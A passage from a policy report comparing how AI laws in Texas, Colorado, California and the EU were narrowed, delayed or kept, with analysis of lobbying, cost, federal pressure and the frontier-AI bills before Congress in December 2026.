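TCAI, an advocacy group that follows state AI bills, reports in *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) that the technology industry and free-market groups objected strongly to the original bill. Capriglione refiled it in March 2025 as HB 149, with its main requirements largely limited to government agencies. The House passed it 146 to 3. Agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI and may not use it for social scoring (rating people by their behaviour in a way that leads to unfair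 treatment).

Private companies are still banned from developing or using AI with the intention of encouraging suicide or crime, or of discriminating unlawfully. Unequal results alone don't prove that intention. Under the first bill, a bank could have breached its duty by failing to notice that its software turned down too many black applicants, but under HB 149 the state would have to show that the bank meant the software to discriminate.

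Capriglione told IAPP that he wanted to protect people from "some of the biggest harms" without being "overburdensome", and that Texas had listened to industry. Bias was one of several harms he had in mind. He also presented AI as an opportunity, a framing that appears in HB 149, which sets up a "sandbox" where companies can test AI with fewer rules. The law took effect in January 2026.

### Europe: a late addition that lasted

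The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law on safety and fundamental rights, which respondents had rated highly in its 2020 consultation. The proposal would have banned a few uses of AI and imposed the heaviest duties on AI in fields such as hiring, credit and policing. It contained no duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, because it regulated AI by its intended purpose and these models have no single purpose.

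Governments had started to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, and their December 2022 position mentioned it but left most details for later. The Parliament's committees received more than 3,000 proposed amendments. The text that members adopted in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, went further than the governments' position and required developers of "foundation models" to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

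Companies and three large member states resisted strict rules for foundation models. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk by itself, according to documents TIME published the following year. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

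The negotiators settled on two levels of obligations in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk.

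In the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" covers more than catastrophe. The preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, but also harmful bias and discrimination. The code of practice of July 2025, which tells companies how to comply, names four risks for special attention: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Catastrophic risks therefore became more prominent after the vote, when specialists turned a vague term into instructions.

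Negotiators cut back some of Parliament's other additions. Members had voted for a complete ban on live face recognition in public places and had rejected exceptions proposed by the centre-right European People's Party. Governments, which run the police, secured exceptions for missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. Parliament also wanted anyone using high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. In the final Act, that duty falls mainly on public services, lenders and insurers.

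### What the Digital Omnibus postponed and added

The duties for high-risk uses, the centre of the Commission's original proposal, have not yet taken effect. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus package, arguing that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

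The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the final amendment delayed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these rules would have started to apply. The rules for general-purpose AI had applied since August 2025.

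The same amendment that delayed a broad set of duties also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated sexual images of children. The Commission hadn't proposed this ban. Parliament and the member states added it in 2026, after users of xAI's Grok chatbot made sexualised pictures of real people. The ban started to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

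### Whether disclosure and narrow bans last longer

Disclosure duties survived under every framing in the four cases. SB 53 requires disclosure about catastrophic risk, Colorado's law about decisions that might be biased, and the AI Act about both. Mills describes a labour example from Connecticut, where since October 2026 employers have had to say in their official notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved. Narrow bans have also done well. Colorado has passed three laws on deepfakes since 2024, and CAID attributes their success to clear harms, identifiable victims and support from both parties.

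But some narrow bans fail. In 2025, Colorado's legislature passed a ban on landlords using software to coordinate rents, and Polis vetoed it as too broad. The ban on live face recognition also targeted a specific harm, but it was much weaker once police wanted exceptions. Newsom signed a ban on deceptive election deepfakes in 2024, and a federal judge blocked most of it about two weeks later on free speech grounds.

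Minnesota's ban on nudification apps is thin evidence of durability because a court could still strike it down. In September a federal judge let the state enforce the ban while xAI's lawsuit continued, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports. The judge based the decision mainly on xAI's delay in suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and the company has appealed.

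Broad duties can also survive. The EU kept its systemic-risk rules, and Illinois now requires yearly independent audits under its AI safety act, according to a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). California had removed audits from SB 53 a year earlier.

The number of companies affected may explain what was kept and cut better than the framing or the type of duty does. Rules for the most advanced models bind a handful of developers. Colorado's 2024 act would have bound employers, landlords, colleges and clinics across the state, and each of those sectors could send a witness or a lobbyist. SB 1047 doesn't fit this explanation, since it covered very few companies and was still vetoed. But its opponents argued that liability would discourage developers from sharing models that others build on, so many more companies thought they had something to lose.

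### Lobbying, cost and federal pressure

The order of events fits well with the idea that lobbying shaped the laws. In Texas the sponsor rewrote the bill after industry protests, and in Colorado talks broke down over liability, the provision that technology companies most disliked. Researchers usually measure lobbying success by comparing what each group asked for with the final text, but nobody appears to have done this for all four laws. Lobbyists also failed at times. Polis signed Colorado's 2024 act even though industry groups such as the Consumer Technology Association urged him to veto it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

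Cost is hard to separate from lobbying because companies lobby hardest against expensive duties. Colorado offers some evidence that cost mattered separately. Polis worried about the expense to state and local governments as well as to business, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025), and his technology office had asked for amendments in 2024. Texas is evidence that lobbying mattered, because legislators who mainly wanted to save public money would hardly have spared private companies and left the main duties on government agencies.

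The dates rule out federal pressure as the main cause of most of the cuts.

| Change | Date | Federal pressure by then |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado drops duties on general-purpose models | May 2024 | None |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | September 2024 | Objections from some members of Congress |
| Texas bill returns without most company duties | March 2025 | Calls for deregulation, but no action against state laws |
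| Colorado delays its act | August 2025 | Warning that states with burdensome rules could lose funding |
| Colorado replaces its act | May 2026 | Presidential order against state AI laws and a lawsuit |

Governor Greg Abbott signed Texas's law while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. In a statement printed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he said he was signing because the outcome in Washington was unclear, and he told agencies to protect the state's federal funding if the ban passed. Nine days after he signed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

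Federal pressure matters most for Colorado's replacement law. On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join xAI's suit, arguing that the 2024 act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting programmes that promote diversity. That exemption had been in the act's first draft. In March the work group had proposed dropping the duty of care, before xAI sued but after President Trump's December 2025 order singled out Colorado's law. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the replacement to both the lawsuit and earlier industry resistance.

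A long delay before a law takes effect may also help its opponents. Colorado allowed 21 months and the AI Act two years for most high-risk uses, and legislators changed both laws before those duties applied. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it and HB 149 about six months after Abbott signed it, and neither has had a comparable rewrite. But demanding duties need more preparation, so the long delays may be a result of demanding provisions as much as a cause of their removal.

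### Proposals before Congress in December 2026

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, besides the bill Sanders and Casar introduced in September. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December, when none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

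| Proposal | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, and developers' liability for harm to third parties from unintended actions |

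All three go further than SB 53, and the SAFE AI Act includes the kind of liability that helped defeat SB 1047 and Colorado's 2025 deal. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, almost as long as the delay that gave Colorado's legislators time to replace their act.
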